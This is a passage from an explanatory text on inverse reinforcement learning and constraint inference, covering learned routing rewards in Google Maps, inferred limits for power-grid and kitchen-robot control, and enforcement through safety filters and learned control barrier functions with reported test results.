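Travellers weigh time against hills, scenery, road surface and other factors, and few could say exactly how. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system that learned these preferences from recorded trips, on a road network with about 200 million states. A hand-designed reward based on travel time and penalties produced driving routes that exactly matched the traveller's own 42.8% of the time. The learned reward raised this to 49.6%, a relative improvement of about 16%. For two-wheelers, the improvement was 24%.

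IRL suits this problem because the destinations keep changing. In a network of 1,000 road segments with three possible turns each, a table of rewards has 3,000 entries, while a table of policies needs 3,000 for every destination, or 3 million if each segment can be a destination. Google can also compute the reward of every segment in advance and leave the routing to a fast search program, whereas a learned policy would have to run at every step of every requested route.

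The reward works for new destinations, but not necessarily in a new region. The system fits a separate reward for each region, so each can reflect local preferences.

A haulage firm that cares only about fuel and wages can write its reward down instead of learning it. If all its lorries make the same trip, behavioural cloning is simpler. If some bridges can't carry a lorry, the firm needs a constraint that forbids crossing them, because the time saved by crossing could outweigh a learned penalty.

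### A safe but inefficient controller

*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives replacing existing control systems as a reason to infer constraints. One example is a power network that automatic programs and human operators run together. Suppose the network has run for years without a blackout, but at a higher cost than necessary. A policy cloned from its records would be just as expensive, and reinforcement learning on cost alone might save money by taking risks the operators avoid. The natural plan is to infer the limits the operators respect, then use constrained reinforcement learning to cut costs within them.

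Constraint inference may wrongly infer a safety rule from the inefficiency the company wants to remove. Suppose the operators always keep a spare generator running. The spare may be essential, because a power network has to withstand the failure of any single component, or it may just waste fuel. If nothing failed while the recordings were made, the recordings look the same in both cases.

*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) presents simulated power-network tasks built with the help of grid operators, who normally prefer to keep the network's original layout. The successful programs in its tests tended to change the layout actively. A constraint learner could conclude from the operators' behavior that changing the layout is forbidden. Their preference may be just a habit, but it may also be a sensible precaution, since there is some debate about how often operators can use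 the switches without wearing out the equipment.

Engineers can reduce this problem by restricting the constraint to quantities that matter for safety, such as the load on each line. They can also show operators each inferred limit and ask why it exists.

Constraint inference is the wrong choice for limits that are already written down, as many of the important ones in power networks are. The tasks designed by Marchesini and colleagues explicitly require that supply meet demand, that no part of the network become isolated, and that overloads stay below a threshold. Inference is useful for the unwritten procedures. If the current controller is already nearly as cheap as a safe one can be, the company might as well clone it.

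### A home robot with many tasks

Constraint inference across tasks suits a kitchen robot that does many chores. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the robot shouldn't break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Each chore has a goal that is fairly easy to state, such as an empty table, while the prohibitions are shared and mostly unspoken. Recordings of other chores also rule out false prohibitions inferred from one chore, as the extra errands did on the two-path map. If household members have different tastes, a method like Shah and colleagues' can fit several rewards and one shared constraint.

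Cloning would be simpler for a robot with a single chore. If family members follow different *rules*, there is no shared constraint to find, and recordings of one person may suggest that another's prohibition doesn't exist. A robot with a stronger hand may need new recordings, or a constraint on the force applied to the plate instead of the command sent to the motor. However many chores it learns from, the robot won't learn not to mix bleach with other cleaning products if mixing them would never have helped with a chore, so someone has to supply that rule.

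### A constraint protects nothing until something enforces it

Constraint inference produces a function that scores states or actions. Keeping a machine within the inferred limits is a separate, forward problem. A learner can be certain that something is forbidden while an agent trained only on reward still does it.

That problem can be hard even when the constraint is known exactly. Marchesini and colleagues tested a reinforcement learner with a Lagrange multiplier on a small network of 14 substations and gave it the true limits. It often exceeded the thresholds, and its overloads were more severe than those of programs trained without constraints. They suspect that it struggled to optimise anything in the constrained task. In the mazes of Zhang and colleagues, even a planner with the true map spent 2% to 6% of its time in forbidden areas in three of the four mazes, because its steering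 controller cut across corners.

#### Enforcement in training

One option is to enforce the constraint during training, so that the policy learns to respect it. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) did this for a humanoid robot with hand-written barrier functions. Suppose a policy chooses a robot's speed, and a barrier limits the speed towards a wall, in metres per second, to half the robot's distance from the wall in metres. One metre away, the limit is 0.5 m/s. If the policy proposes 0.8 m/s, a filter reduces this to 0.5 m/s before the robot moves, and a safety term in the reward discourages the original proposal. Over time, the policy learns to propose safe speeds itself.

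After its policy was trained in simulation, the physical robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter, under commands that would have made ordinary policies fail. Running without a filter saves computation on the robot, but nothing corrects the policy if it makes an unsafe choice in a situation the training didn't cover.

#### Enforcement by a run-time filter

The alternative is to leave the filter on permanently. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that this doesn't have to reduce performance, contrary to what many researchers have assumed. Their ideal filter changes an action only if that action could take the machine out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe indefinitely. A learner that starts inside this set and trains with the filter never fails. If its algorithm finds an optimal policy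 for the filtered environment, that policy earns as much reward as the best safe policy, provided the filter stays on. In tests on Safety-Gymnasium, filtered learners had no violations during training, and their final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered learners.

The largest safe set is everything outside the backward reachable tube. Constraint inference recovers this tube from ideal demonstrations, so in principle the filter can use an inferred constraint directly. But the learned set has errors in practice, and the theorem doesn't cover them. If the constraint forbids too much, the machine loses reward, and if it forbids too little, the filter lets failures through.

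A filter that checks only for immediate violations can also let the machine reach a state where no safe action is left. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a filter that simulates each proposed action and rejects it if a line would overload. In a small simulated network, with episodes of at most 200 steps, a learned policy kept the network running for an average of 164 steps without the filter and 188 with it. When actions were chosen at random, the network ran for only 102 steps with the filter, probably because those actions led to states where the filter could no longer find a safe action.

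### From demonstrations to a neural barrier

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) combines inference and enforcement in one procedure. The procedure needs safe demonstrations, the machine's dynamics, and a *reference controller* that can do the task but ignores safety. This controller takes the place of the known reward. If the expert departs from what the controller would do, the method assumes safety was the reason.

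The procedure trains two neural networks, a constraint that labels states as safe or unsafe and a barrier that the filter uses. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the reference controller from random starting points, and label a state unsafe if the constraint network's score is at least a threshold $\delta$. At first the network outputs zero everywhere, so every state counts as safe.
2. Train the barrier $B$ to be positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and to satisfy the barrier condition on steps between safe states.
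3. Run the reference controller again, now with a filter based on $B$.
4. Train the constraint network to output 1 in the states that this filtered controller visits and −1 in the states that the expert visits.

If the state $x$ changes at the rate $f(x)+g(x)u$ under action $u$, the filter chooses the action closest to the reference controller's that satisfies

$$\nabla B(x)\,\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)+\alpha B(x)\;\geq\;0$$

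The first term is the rate at which $B$ changes, so this is the earlier barrier condition in continuous time.

Yang and Sibai compared this barrier with one trained on true safety labels and with an earlier method that treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. The table shows the share of simulated runs that entered a failure state, then the share that succeeded.

| System | Inferred labels | True labels | Edge of the data |
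|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0%, 80.6% | 0%, 86.2% | 0%, 9.8% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2%, 99.8% | 0.6%, 99.4% | 5.0%, 95.0% |
| Car at constant speed | 1.8%, 97.6% | 0.3%, 99.6% | 69.3%, 6.4% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1%, 77.2% | 1.5%, 98.0% | 75.0%, 0% |

Inferred labels worked nearly as well as true ones for the pendulum and the car, but not for the quadrotor, which has six state variables. About half of the quadrotor's extra collisions came from a shortcut Yang and Sibai took to save time. They trained the barrier only once, at the end, and until then searched a grid of possible actions for one that the constraint network allowed. With the full procedure, collisions fell to 9.3% and training took about 25% longer.

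The barrier was clearly useful. When Yang and Sibai left it out and checked the quadrotor's actions directly against the learned constraint, 32.1% of runs ended in a collision. A finer grid of actions reduced the collision rate to 24.2% but took about seven times as long as the filter with the barrier.

These tests favoured the method because the experts were reference controllers with a safety filter, so they departed from the reference only for safety. A human expert might also depart from it out of habit or for comfort, and the method would then label some safe states as unsafe.

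The results also depend heavily on $\delta$, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across the four systems. Yang and Sibai recommend choosing it by performance on validation data. But counting failures there requires someone who can recognise them, so the method doesn't entirely remove the need for safety labels. Since the barrier is a trained network, nothing guarantees that a safe action exists wherever $B$ is positive.

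### When to write the rule down or label examples

If people already know a rule and can measure what it refers to, they should write it down. For example, a power line's thermal limit is available from its manufacturer or operator. Inferring it from recordings would require operators who regularly came close to the limit, and would still produce only an estimate.

Written rules are less useful when a limit depends on many circumstances. Liu and colleagues give the example of merging on a motorway, where the right gap depends on speed, traffic and weather. A fixed gap would be too small in fast traffic on a wet road or too large in a slow queue. Such a rule is a good candidate for inference, since drivers adjust their gaps all the time but rarely think about a formula.

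Labelling is better when people can recognise a violation but can't define it, and when unsafe examples already exist or are easy to produce, for instance in a simulator. It also covers dangers like the quarry. The quadrotor results show how much accurate labels can help, but those labels came from a known barrier function. People would make mistakes, especially about states where a crash is inevitable but hasn't happened yet.

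The approaches can also work together. Vishwakarma and colleagues suggest combining a known barrier with a learned one by taking the smaller value in each state:

$$h(s) = \min\{h_{\text{known}}(s),\; h_{\text{learned}}(s)\}$$

A state then counts as safe only if both barriers classify it as safe, so the learned barrier can add restrictions but can't relax a written one. They also suggest adding any recordings of unsafe behaviour directly to the unsafe training data. They tested neither idea, and the combination needs testing because two valid barriers can conflict. On a narrow road with a wall on one side and a cyclist on the other, every action that satisfies one barrier may violate the other.
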